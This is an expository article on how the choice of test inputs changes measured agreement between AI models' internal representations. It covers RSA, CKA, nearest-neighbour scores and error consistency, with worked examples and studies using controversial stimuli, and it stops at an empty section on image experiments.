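# How the choice of test inputs changes measured agreement between AI models' representations

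## How agreement between models is measured, and why the inputs matter

Representational alignment is how similarly two information-processing systems arrange the same inputs internally. The systems may be two people, a brain and a computer model of it, or two artificial neural networks. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) found half a dozen other names for this idea in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, including "representational similarity" and "latent space alignment". In all three fields, researchers usually show both systems the same set of stimuli (individual test inputs, such as images or sentences), record each system's internal responses, and summarize the comparison as a number.

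The measured alignment between two models depends on the stimuli as well as on the models. This is well known, and Muttenthaler and colleagues put the selection of data and stimuli first in their list of open problems. But when a paper reports an alignment of 0.5 between two models, readers can easily remember the 0.5 as a property of the models alone.

### Representations, and why units do not match up

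A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units. For a given stimulus, each unit outputs one number, called its activation. The model's representation of the stimulus at a layer is the vector of that layer's activations. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes populations of neurons in the same way, with each stimulus as a point in a space that has one axis per unit. The content of the representation lies in the positions of the points relative to one another. If the points for two dogs are close together and the point for a truck is far away, later stages of processing can easily treat the dogs alike.

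Subtracting one model's vectors from another's does not work as a comparison. The two layers may differ in width, say 1,280 units against 1,536. Even at equal width, the seventh unit of one model has no relation to the seventh unit of the other. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, illustrate this by comparing a network with a copy whose units have been reordered. The order of the units is arbitrary, so the two representations should count as identical, yet the unit-by-unit difference is almost never zero.

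A useful score has to disregard some differences between representations, but it can disregard too many. For example, a score could stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of the activations, including stretching and shearing as well as shuffling the units. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that such a score is useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are stimuli, because all full-rank representations then get the same value. This is a practical problem when a study uses about a thousand stimuli and layers wider than that. The usual compromise is to disregard rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, which preserve the ratios between distances.

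### The scores

The oldest of the scores in common use comes from neuroscience, where the matching problem is worse: a voxel in a brain scan has no counterpart among the units of a model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed a way round it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). For each system, compute the distance $d$ between its representations of every pair of stimuli and put the results in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), with entries $D_{ij} = d(f(x_i), f(x_j))$, where $f(x_i)$ is the representation of stimulus $x_i$. A popular choice for $d$ is one minus the correlation between the two vectors. The size of an RDM depends only on the number of stimuli, so the RDMs of two systems line up entry by entry whatever the systems consist of. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is then the correlation between them, taken over each pair once:

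$$\mathrm{RSA}(A,B) = \mathrm{corr}\big(\{D^A_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{D^B_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

Some researchers use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and others the rank (Spearman) correlation. RSA depends on all the distances between inputs, and in a varied test set most of those are distances between unlike things. With ten categories of a hundred images each, about nine in ten pairs contain images from different categories.

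Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks, works with similarities instead of distances. Let $X$ be a table with one row per stimulus and one column per unit of model A, after subtracting each column's mean, and let $Y$ be the same for model B. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

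where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number comes out of comparing the two stimulus-by-stimulus tables of dot products, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, entry by entry. It runs from 0 to 1. CKA weights each direction in the activation space by how much of the variance it explains, so it is sensitive above all to the few directions along which the stimuli spread out most. It does have a good track record on one basic test. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks of identical design from different random starting weights, took a layer from one network, and looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time. Linear regression managed 45.4%, and the best variant of an older method, canonical correlation analysis, 15.1%.

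Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tried CKA first and saw only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same kind. They argued that it was too strict for their purpose, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model makes an orange and Bill Gates. They switched to a mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. For each stimulus $i$, list its $k$ nearest neighbours among the other stimuli in model A, $N^A_k(i)$, do the same in model B, and take the average overlap:

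$$m_k(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^A_k(i) \cap N^B_k(i)|}{k}$$

Two models with unrelated neighbour lists would score about $k/n$, which *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) puts at 0.0098 for ten neighbours among 1,024 stimuli. The score depends only on which stimuli are nearest, not on their order within the list or their actual distances. Identifying the nearest stimuli requires finer distinctions when the test set is more crowded, and Koepke and colleagues found that scores between image and text models fall sharply on much larger sets.

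The same group at MIT that adopted the neighbour score also defined a hybrid, CKNNA, which is CKA restricted to near neighbours. In the notation of *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning that also uses it, CKNNA is

$$\mathrm{CKNNA} = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j} \alpha_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j} \alpha_{ij} K_{ij}^2\ \sum_{i\neq j} \alpha_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

with $\alpha_{ij} = 1$ when $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both models and 0 otherwise. (The formula that Huh and colleagues print can also be read with each model's own neighbour pairs below the line. On that reading, a pair that is close in only one of the models lowers the score instead of dropping out.) CKNNA is sensitive to the sizes of the similarities between near neighbours, and, less obviously, to where those neighbours sit relative to the average of the whole test set.

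Procrustes alignment takes a more literal approach: rotate or reflect one cloud of points until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measure what is left over. With $X$ and $Y$ centred as before, and the narrower one padded with zeros, the distance is

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|X - YQ\|_F$$

Williams and colleagues also give a version that ignores overall size and reports an angle, with 0° for identical shapes. Because Procrustes alignment squares the mismatches, it is sensitive mainly to the large-scale shape of the cloud. Unlike the correlation-based scores, it also gives each stimulus its own leftover mismatch. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) align several models to one average and use these leftover mismatches to rank the stimuli.

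These scores are of little use for telling whether individual units in two networks respond to the same things, because they are unaffected by rotations, which mix the units together. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) proposes a measure for comparing individual units.

### Six items and two models

A small example shows how much the test set can affect measured agreement. Suppose each model has a single unit, so its representation of an input is a position on a line.

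| | cat | dog | fox | car | van | truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20 | 21 | 23 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 23 | 22 |

Six items make 15 pairs. In model A, for example, the distance from cat to dog is 1, from cat to car 20, and from fox to car 17. In model B the same three distances are 3, 20 and 18. Over all 15 pairs, the two models' distances correlate at 0.98, from which a reader would conclude that the models represent the items in nearly the same way.

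If we keep the same models but test them only on the animals, cat and dog are 1 apart in model A, dog and fox 2, and cat and fox 3. In model B, those distances are 3, 1 and 2. The closest pair in A is the most distant pair in B, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.5. Testing only on the vehicles also gives −0.5.

In both models, the six distances within categories average 2 and the nine distances between categories average 20. This gap accounts for 99% of the covariance between the two RDMs, so it produces almost all of the 0.98, and the finer arrangement of the items has little effect. A test set with both animals and vehicles mostly measures whether the models separate the two categories, which both models do.

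Changing the score helps less than one might hope:

| Score | All six items | Animals only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RSA, Pearson | 0.98 | −0.50 |
| RSA, Spearman | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Procrustes angle | 7° | 60° |
| CKNNA, k = 2 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mutual nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The CKNNA row is surprising because selecting a subset of stimuli changes the score even when every item keeps the same neighbours. With two neighbours per item, CKNNA counts only pairs within a category, even on the full set, but the gap between animals and vehicles still affects the score through centring. On the full set, both models place every animal far to one side of the overall average, so the product for any two animals is large and positive in both models, whatever their order. Removing the vehicles moves the average into the middle of the animals, and then only the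 animals' order affects the score.

The nearest-neighbour score stays at 0.33 when the six items are reduced to the three animals, because every item's nearest neighbour belongs to its own category in both models. But the probability of guessing the nearest neighbour at random rises from one in five to one in two, so 0.33 is better than chance on the full set and worse than chance on the animals. At k = 2 the score would be 1 on both sets, since both models keep the categories apart in the full set and each animal has only two possible neighbours in the smaller one.

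Real networks show a milder form of the same pattern. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of one image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached about 85% accuracy. On 1,000 test images from ten categories, the RDMs of two copies shared 44% of their variance on average at the final layer (a correlation of roughly 0.67). When the researchers averaged the representations of the images in each category and compared the ten averages, the shared variance rose to 88%. Averages over random groupings of the same images gave significantly lower agreement, so averaging alone does not explain the increase. The copies arranged the categories in nearly the same way but arranged the images within each category rather differently.

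For language models the gap looks wider. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, kept the stimuli fixed and changed how much each pair of sentences counted towards RSA. Across 16 models, agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs and about 0.10 when only the closest pairs counted. They also simulated 20 points in five classes and found that the difference could go either way. Shuffling the points within each class gave 0.93 over all pairs and −0.16 for nearest neighbours, while keeping each class intact and rearranging the classes gave 0.14 over all pairs and 1.00 for nearest neighbours. The drop is therefore a finding about those language models rather than a consequence of the method, and the overall score alone would not have shown it.

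### The claim that made the scores matter

These scores interested mainly specialists until Huh and colleagues used them as evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave. In the analogy, images and texts are shadows of one underlying world, and models recover more of that world as they grow larger and more capable. The main test compared models trained on images with models trained on text, which is possible because the scores need only the same list of stimuli on both sides. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to the image model and the captions to the language model, then measured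 the overlap between each pair's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. Better language models aligned more closely with the image models. The highest score was 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means the models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten on average, where chance would give about a tenth of a neighbour. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or weak alignment with most of the structure missing.

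The claim that models are converging on reality is a bold one to rest on about a thousand Wikipedia images, though 78 vision models were also compared with one another on a separate set of 1,000 photographs of places. If the claim is right, it should hold for almost any sensible set of inputs. If the score is higher for some images and lower for others, then either the models converge on only part of what they represent, or the score also reflects something other than convergence.

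### Three ways to choose the stimuli

The simplest policy is to sample at random from a large pool. The result then estimates the average over that pool, whatever mixture it contains. In the six-item example there are 20 ways to pick three items. The 18 that mix animals and vehicles all give an RSA above 0.98, and the two that are all animals or all vehicles give −0.5. A random pick averages about 0.84, which describes the pool fairly but is a poor guide to any particular test. Random samples also tend to become standard sets that later studies reuse. Hosseini and colleagues, for example, used the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as the original study. In neuroscience, *Overfitting the Literature to One Set of Stimuli and Data* counted more than 35 publications that rest on one set of images and the brain recordings made with it, and warned of a bias in the literature.

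A second policy is to measure how well a group of models agree on each stimulus, or on each candidate set, and keep those with the highest or lowest agreement. In the example, this means searching the 20 triples for the best or worst one, which can produce nearly perfect agreement or clear disagreement between the same two models. Hosseini and colleagues applied this policy to four vision models. The images on which those models agreed most gave up to twice as much alignment with language models as the images on which they agreed least. This kind of selection can strongly affect measured agreement, but it is risky because the criterion and the outcome are the same sort of quantity. If someone picks stimuli because models A and B agree on them, the selection guarantees a finding that A and B agree. The result becomes informative when the test involves models that were not used in the selection,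 such as the language models in that study.

Images can also be selected by difficulty, based on whether models or people give the right answer. An image is easy if every classifier labels it correctly and hard if most of them fail. This criterion uses outputs rather than internal geometry, so it is less directly tied to the agreement score. Two networks can both label a photograph as a dog while placing it near quite different images in their representations. But classifiers' answers agree by definition on images they all get right, so choosing easy images partly selects for agreement. And if the hard images are mostly those that require fine distinctions within a category, a hard set will lack broad contrasts, much like the animals-only test above.

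However the inputs were chosen, a shift in the score has more than one possible explanation. The models may treat some inputs similarly and others differently, as in the six-item example, where they differ on the animals whichever items are selected. Or the selected stimuli may be more spread out or more tightly bunched, so that almost any pair of competent models would have shown the same rise or fall. Even a low score does not prove on its own that two networks do different things. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show that when the inputs have certain symmetries, functionally equivalent networks can have different similarity matrices. So if a score doubles on one selection of images and falls on another, the change alone does not show whether the cause is the models or the inputs.

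## Images that every classifier gets right, gets wrong, or disputes

Researchers who compare image classifiers by their answers encountered the same problem some years earlier. The problem is easier to understand with classifiers because each answer is either right or wrong. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most images even if they work very differently, so the useful evidence is which images each one gets wrong.

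### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a score for this, which they call error consistency. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If classifiers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ made their mistakes independently, the expected share would be

$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use for agreement between raters, applied to these two numbers:

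$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Kappa is 0 when the errors overlap as much as independent errors would, 1 when the classifiers fail on exactly the same images, and negative when the errors overlap less than chance. The correction for chance is large. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on how vision models group shapes, notes that two independent observers with 95% accuracy agree on 90.5% of items.

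In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa more concretely. If one classifier copies some of the other's answers and produces the rest independently, at the same accuracy, kappa equals the share it copied.

Geirhos and colleagues tested people and convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition, on line drawings, silhouettes and images with swapped textures. The networks were more consistent with one another in their mistakes than people were. In two of the three experiments, consistency between the networks and people was close to zero.

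### Trivial, impossible and in between

Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, first looked for the cause of agreement in the models. They trained 13 variants of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, and found error consistency near 0.7 whatever they changed. They then tested 11 very different models, including self-supervised networks, vision transformers and recurrent networks, on the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and sorted the images by how many models got each one right. They found that 46.0% of the images were "trivial", meaning at least 10 of the 11 models got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning at least 10 got them wrong. The other 42.5% fell in between. Meding and colleagues call this pattern dichotomous data difficulty.

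These shares are far larger than chance would produce. If 11 models with 70% accuracy erred independently, about 11% of images would count as trivial by the same rule, and only two or three of the 50,000 validation images would count as impossible. The actual number of impossible images is about 5,750. Wrong labels do not account for all of these images, according to the paper. People can also see much of what makes an image easy or hard for a network. When asked to pick the easier of two images, they were right 81.4% of the time.

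To see how such a test set affects kappa, suppose two classifiers are each 70% accurate on 10,000 images with the same proportions. Both get all the trivial images right and all the impossible ones wrong, so each must get 2,400 of the 4,250 in-between images right. Suppose also that their errors on those in-between images are independent.

| | Images | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
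| Trivial | 4,600 | 4,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 1,150 | 0 | 1,150 | 0 |
| In between | 4,250 | 1,355 | 805 | 2,090 |
| All | 10,000 | 5,955 | 1,955 | 2,090 |

The classifiers agree on 79% of all images. With 70% accuracy and independent errors, they would agree on 58%, so kappa is (0.79 − 0.58)/0.42, or about 0.50. On the in-between images they agree 51% of the time, which is exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

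Under the copying interpretation, a kappa of 0.50 looks as if one classifier took half its answers from the other. Nothing of the kind happens in this example. The whole 0.50 comes from images that are easy for both or hard for both. If $\theta_i$ is the probability that either classifier gets image $i$ right, and the two are otherwise independent, then

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{p(1-p)}$$

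where $p$ is their shared accuracy. In the example, that is 0.106 divided by 0.21. Kappa therefore depends directly on how widely the test images vary in difficulty. *More Accurate, Less Human* derives a similar identity for comparisons with people, in which error consistency is a rescaled covariance between a model's correct answers and the share of people who get each item right.

When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, consistency between their models fell, often towards zero. They concluded that those images had hidden differences between the models.

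### Does the removal lower agreement by construction?

One objection to removing the images on which models agree is that doing so lowers measured agreement whatever the models are like. This is true for a pool of two models, because only their disagreements remain. If each model was right half the time, kappa drops to −1.

With three independent models at 50% accuracy, a quarter of the images are unanimous. On each of the others, two models are on one side and one is on the other, so any given pair agrees on a third of them, where chance would give a half. Kappa comes out at −0.33, although the models' errors were independent to begin with. For a pool of $m$ such models the value is

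$$\kappa = -\frac{1}{2^{m-1}-1}$$

which is −0.14 for four models, −0.07 for five and −0.001 for eleven. Also discarding images with a single dissenter moves the last figure only to −0.01. At 70% accuracy it would be −0.03. So on this calculation a pool of eleven is large enough, and the fall that Meding and colleagues saw was not an artefact of a small pool.

The calculation assumes independent models, though, for which unanimity among eleven is rare. On ImageNet it is common. Suppose instead that images vary smoothly in difficulty: the probability that a model gets an image right is spread evenly from 0 to 1, all the models share it, and their errors are otherwise independent. There is no dichotomy here, and the models do not differ in any systematic way. Kappa for two of them still depends heavily on the selection:

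| Test images | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| All images | 0.33 |
| In-between images, as sorted by eleven other models | 0.19 |
| In-between images, as sorted by a pool of eleven that includes both models | 0.09 |

The drop from 0.33 to 0.19 comes from removing the easiest and hardest images, which leaves less variation in difficulty for the models to share. The further drop to 0.09 comes from letting the two models help choose the images. Some images are discarded because both models sided with the majority. So even with eleven models, measured agreement can fall most of the way to zero without the models disagreeing in any meaningful way.

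Differences in accuracy add to the effect. Klein and colleagues stress that kappa cannot be high when two classifiers have clearly different accuracies, and removing the images that every classifier gets right or every classifier gets wrong widens that gap. If two models score 65% and 75% on a test set with the ImageNet proportions, their kappa can be at most 0.76. On the remaining images, their accuracies are 45% and 68%, and their kappa can be at most 0.55.

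Meding and colleagues defend removing the easiest and hardest images on the ground that only the images in between could be responsible for differences between two models' decisions. This is a good guide to where to look, because an image that every model labels correctly can't be used to distinguish them, and nearly half of the ImageNet validation set is close to that state. But to judge how much lower the score on the remaining images should be before concluding that the models work differently, one needs a baseline such as the one in the table, fitted to the real distribution of difficulty. Calling the easiest and hardest images a mask is also a choice, since it is a rather striking fact about the eleven dissimilar models that they fail together on thousands of images.

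Testing a model that took no part in sorting the images removes the drop from 0.19 to 0.09 in the example above, but the range of difficulty is still narrower. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) used 12 classifiers to set the difficulty of each image and tested the remaining one. The paper concluded that the classifiers tend to make similar mistakes, while people's answers followed the classifiers' difficulty ranking only weakly. People can apparently tell which images will be hard for a network, even when they don't find those images hard themselves.

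On language benchmarks, too, models often all succeed or all fail on the same questions. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tests six language models on Bazi, a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling. All six models answered 44.86% of the questions correctly, and all six got 8.19% wrong. All six were right on 58.8% of the questions about theory, but on 25.3% of those about worked cases. The paper uses the models' answers to build a harder version of the test, and warns that selecting questions this way can change the spectrum of difficulty.

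Shared difficulty also matters when comparing models' internal representations. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) links a similar difficulty measure to how consistently models represent an image.

### The 1,000 most disputed images

Cheung, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Let's disagree to agree*, extended the search for informative images to a much larger pool. They were motivated by growing evidence that large vision models learn similar representations, which makes it hard to tell which model best resembles biological vision. They collected 1,355 vision models, from AlexNet, the weakest, to EVA-02, a large vision transformer, and looked for the photographs on which the models disagreed most.

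The selection uses the labels that models assign, without asking whether the labels are correct. Let $T_{ij}$ be the number of models that give image $i$ the label $j$, and $n_i$ the number of models that label the image at all. The agreement on that image is

$$p_{agree,i} = \frac{\sum_j T_{ij}^2 - n_i}{n_i(n_i - 1)}$$

An image's agreement score is the probability that two models picked at random give it the same label. The score comes from Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. If seven of ten models label a photograph "wolf" and three label it "husky", the score is (49 + 9 − 10)/90, or 0.53.

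This formula can rank an image very differently than error consistency does. If ten models give an image ten different wrong labels, error consistency counts that as complete agreement because all ten are wrong, while this formula gives 0. If all ten give the same wrong label, both measures count it as full agreement. Meding and colleagues' impossible images could therefore include some of the most disputed images as well as some of the least disputed. The formula ignores correctness, so the search works even on unlabelled photographs.

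Cheung and colleagues selected the 1,000 images with the lowest agreement between models from the ImageNet validation set, and did the same for ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects designed to control for biases such as typical backgrounds. Overall agreement was necessarily lower on the selected images than on the full sets, because the images were chosen for low agreement. But agreement also fell within groups of models with similar accuracy, across a wide range of accuracy levels. The low agreement therefore doesn't come only from strong models labeling an image one way and weak models another, which would have left agreement within each group high. High accuracy limits the drop, because models that are all correct must agree.

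In a small experiment in the same paper, Cheung and colleagues used CKA to compare the representations of 100 convolutional and 100 attention models. A unit in a convolutional layer responds to a small patch of its input, while an attention layer, the main component of transformers, can combine information from the whole image at once. The researchers drew images of squares set random distances apart, which should bring out this difference. On ImageNet photographs, the two families were hard to tell apart. On the squares, they separated clearly, with high similarity within each family and lower similarity between them.

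The result with the squares is good evidence that a standard photographic test set can hide a real difference in how models arrange their inputs. The squares were chosen because of a hypothesis about the two designs, not through a search for low scores, so the selection did not guarantee the outcome. The photographs are weaker evidence of this. Cheung and colleagues show that models label the 1,000 disputed images differently, but they report no CKA scores for those images, and models can disagree about an image's label while largely agreeing on where it sits relative to other images.

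### Making images for models to dispute

Instead of searching for disputed images, one can make them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this for small classifiers of handwritten digits and of everyday objects. In the simplest form of their method, an image $x$ is controversial between models A and B to the degree

$$c(x) = \min\{p_A(y_a \mid x),\ p_B(y_b \mid x)\}$$

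where $p_A(y_a \mid x)$ is the probability that model A gives to one class, say the digit 7, and $p_B(y_b \mid x)$ is the probability that model B gives to another, say 3. Starting from random noise, an optimiser adjusts the pixels until this number is high. Golan and colleagues then asked people what they saw. People cannot agree with both models, so their answers count against at least one.

Many of the images made for pairs of ordinary classifiers looked like meaningless patterns to people, though the models confidently identified digits in them. The models that best predicted people's answers learn what images of each class look like, as well as how to tell the classes apart. But on ordinary test digits, conventional classifiers did better than the model that was best overall. The choice of images therefore affected both which model seemed most human and how much the models differed.

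Cheung and colleagues chose real photographs because natural inputs produce natural behaviour, which is what most researchers want to explain. Disagreements over photographs also clearly matter outside the laboratory. However, this method can find only disagreements over images already in the collection. Golan and colleagues argue that natural images, even controversial ones, are not enough, because a flexible model trained on photographs can predict people's labels for similar photographs while relying on quite different features from those people use.

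In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter, and checked how well nine language models predicted the answers. With random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly. With Reddit pairs chosen because two models disagreed about them, six of the nine models were significantly less accurate than predictions based on other people's answers. Altering sentences word by word to create disagreement separated the models further. Eight fell short of that human benchmark, and the three weakest did worse than guessing. However, some of the altered sentences were unnatural, such as "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys".

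*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to ImageNet-sized classifiers. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 images on which pairs of classifiers disagree. All the classifiers had been trained to resist small, deliberate distortions. The images are closer to photographs than those made by noise-based synthesis, and people mostly agreed with one another about them. But each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it.

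Part of that result follows from the design. People chose between the two labels that the two models preferred, so every answer matched exactly one model of the pair, and the average over the four models had to be 50%. An individual model could still have done much better than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one model's preferences, that model scored about 86%. The informative finding is therefore that none of the four stood out. Better evidence comes from 17 robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. On average, they matched individual people 67.3% of the time, while people matched each other 81.3% of the time. The design didn't fix that gap in advance, but its size is specific to images on which similar classifiers disagree.

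Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, applied the idea to representations. They compared six networks that shared a basic design but were trained for different tasks, using the distances each network puts between pairs of faces. On random faces, layers of different networks gave similar patterns of distances, and for computer-generated faces seen from the front, all six networks predicted people's similarity judgments about equally well. On pairs of faces optimised for disagreement, the networks' distances separated into distinct clusters. The optimisation was meant to produce this separation, but on the optimised pairs the networks also differed in how well they predicted the judgments of the study's 864 participants, who had no part in the optimisation.

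## Sets of sentences and images optimised for high or low agreement, tested against the brain

Golan and colleagues made stimuli on which models disagree so that they could use people's answers to tell which model was wrong. Hosseini, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2023), in *Teasing apart the representational spaces of ANN language models*, tried a similar strategy with brain recordings instead of answers. Several quite different language models predicted people's brain responses to ordinary sentences well, so the researchers searched for sentences that the models represent differently. All the models predicted brain responses to these sentences poorly, although the researchers had expected some to do better than others.

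This result grew into a larger study by Hosseini, Casto and colleagues, *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, which adds both images and stimuli chosen for high agreement. It came out as a preprint in December 2024, and *Resume Eghbal Hosseini* still listed it as one in 2026.

### Universality and individuality

The preprint considers two explanations of why so many models predict brain responses. The universality hypothesis is that models predict the brain through what they have in common, and that anything peculiar to one model is absent from the brain. The individuality hypothesis is that different models resemble the brain in different ways, so a peculiarity of one model may also be present in the brain. The answer matters to neuroscientists who rank models by how well they match the brain. If the universality hypothesis holds, "model comparison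 is futile", according to *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025), CCN's announcement of a conference debate in which Hosseini spoke for universality.

A small calculation shows where the predictions differ. Describe each model's pattern of distances between stimuli as a mixture of a part $S$ that all the models share and a part $U_m$ that belongs to model $m$ alone:

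$$M_m = aS + bU_m, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

All the parts have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another, so any two models correlate at $a^2$, which is their agreement. Suppose the brain's pattern correlates at 0.5 with $S$. If universality holds, the brain is uncorrelated with every $U_m$, and every model correlates with the brain at $0.5a$. If individuality holds, the brain might also correlate at 0.5 with one model's $U_m$, and that model would correlate with the brain at $0.5(a+b)$.

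| Correlation with the brain | Agreement 0.64 | Agreement 0.16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universality: every model | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Individuality: the model that resembles the brain | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Individuality: all other models | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Under either hypothesis, most models match the brain less well on low-agreement stimuli. The hypotheses differ over whether the match drops for every model or stays the same for one. A drop for every model supports universality, though it would also happen if the brain resembled a model the researchers had left out. Universality in this sense does not require brains and models to be alike overall. In the first row of the table, the shared part accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the brain's pattern.

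### Choosing a set by swapping

For the sentences, the researchers started from a pool of 8,409, each between 6 and 19 words long, taken from Universal Dependencies, a collection of text that linguists have annotated for grammar. They chose seven language models with diverse designs that had predicted brain responses well in earlier work: RoBERTa, XLNet, BERT, XLM, GPT-2 XL, ALBERT and CTRL. All seven date from 2018 or 2019 and are tiny by current standards. The search for a low-agreement set of 200 sentences then goes like this:

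1. Draw 200 sentences at random.
2. For each model, compute the RDM of those sentences, which holds 19,900 distances.
3. Correlate the RDMs of each of the 21 pairs of models, and average the 21 correlations.
4. Replace one of the sentences with another from the pool, and compute the average again.
5. Keep the swap if the average has fallen. Otherwise undo it.
6. Go on swapping until it no longer helps.

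To build a high-agreement set, one keeps the swaps that raise the average instead.

The search has to take a shortcut like this because there are more than $10^{400}$ ways to pick 200 sentences from the pool. It can stop at a set that no single swap improves, even though a better set exists. This matters little here because the selected set only has to differ clearly from a random one.

The result depends more on the set as a whole than on the individual sentences in it. Swapping one sentence changes 199 of the 19,900 distances in each RDM, those between the new sentence and the other 199. Whether a sentence is selected therefore depends on which sentences are already in the set, and *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* criticises the method for this. In the six-item example at the start, the same cat and dog helped to produce near-perfect agreement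 when the set included a truck and clear disagreement when it included a fox.

### The sentence experiments

In the first experiment, eight people listened to the 200 low-agreement sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Each sentence lasted two to six seconds and was followed by a four-second gap. The researchers measured responses in each person's language areas, which they had located using a separate task.

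They then fitted a regression to predict each voxel's response from the activations of each model's units. They tested it on sentences not used in the fitting, correlating the predicted responses with the measured ones. They divided this correlation by a ceiling based on how similar responses to the same sentences were across people. For example, a correlation of 0.2 under a ceiling of 0.4 would give a score of 0.5.

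Predicting voxels with a regression is a different kind of comparison from the RSA used to select the sentences. RSA uses the distances in a model without reweighting its units, while a regression can rely mostly on a few useful units and ignore the others. Two models with quite different RDMs could therefore, in principle, predict the same voxels equally well. So low agreement between the models' RDMs did not guarantee that any of them would fail to predict the brain, let alone all of them.

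But all seven did predict it poorly compared with their results on Pereira2018, an older set of recordings that researchers often use as a benchmark. That comparison alone is weak evidence because the two datasets have different participants and different sentences, and the sentences could differ in many ways besides how much models agree on them.

Hosseini and colleagues addressed this in the 2023 study by returning to Pereira2018, which consists of two experiments with 243 and 384 sentences. They selected 100 sentences on which the models' representations were as similar as possible, 100 on which they were as different as possible, and 100 at random. The models predicted brain responses best on the high-agreement sentences, worst on the low-agreement ones, and in between on the random ones. Because all the responses came from the same existing recordings, this is better evidence than the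 first experiment, even though the sentences were selected from far fewer than 8,409 candidates.

The preprint's second experiment repeats the three-way comparison with new recordings from twelve people. The high-agreement, random and low-agreement sets had 80 sentences each. Agreement was 1.767 for the high set, 1.097 for the random and 0.836 for the low. Five of the seven models predicted brain responses significantly better on the high-agreement sentences.

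Some of these agreement values exceed 1, the maximum for a correlation, so they are not plain averages of the 21 correlations. They could be 2 minus the average distance between RDMs, where distance is 1 minus the correlation. That scale runs from 0 to 2, with 1 for unrelated RDMs. On it, the three sets would have average correlations of 0.77, 0.10 and −0.16. The last would be remarkably close to −1/6 (about −0.167), the lowest average correlation possible among seven RDMs. Because the scale is uncertain, it is safer to use the values only to compare sets that the same models scored.

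Even so, the search raised agreement much more than it lowered it. The high set is 0.67 above the random set, while the low set is 0.26 below it. Comparing high and low sentences therefore largely means comparing high-agreement sentences with ordinary ones.

The two models without a significant difference may not be the exceptions expected under individuality. Such exceptions would have to predict responses to low-agreement sentences well, which no model did in the first experiment. With only 80 sentences in a set, a significance test can easily miss a real difference.

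### The image experiments

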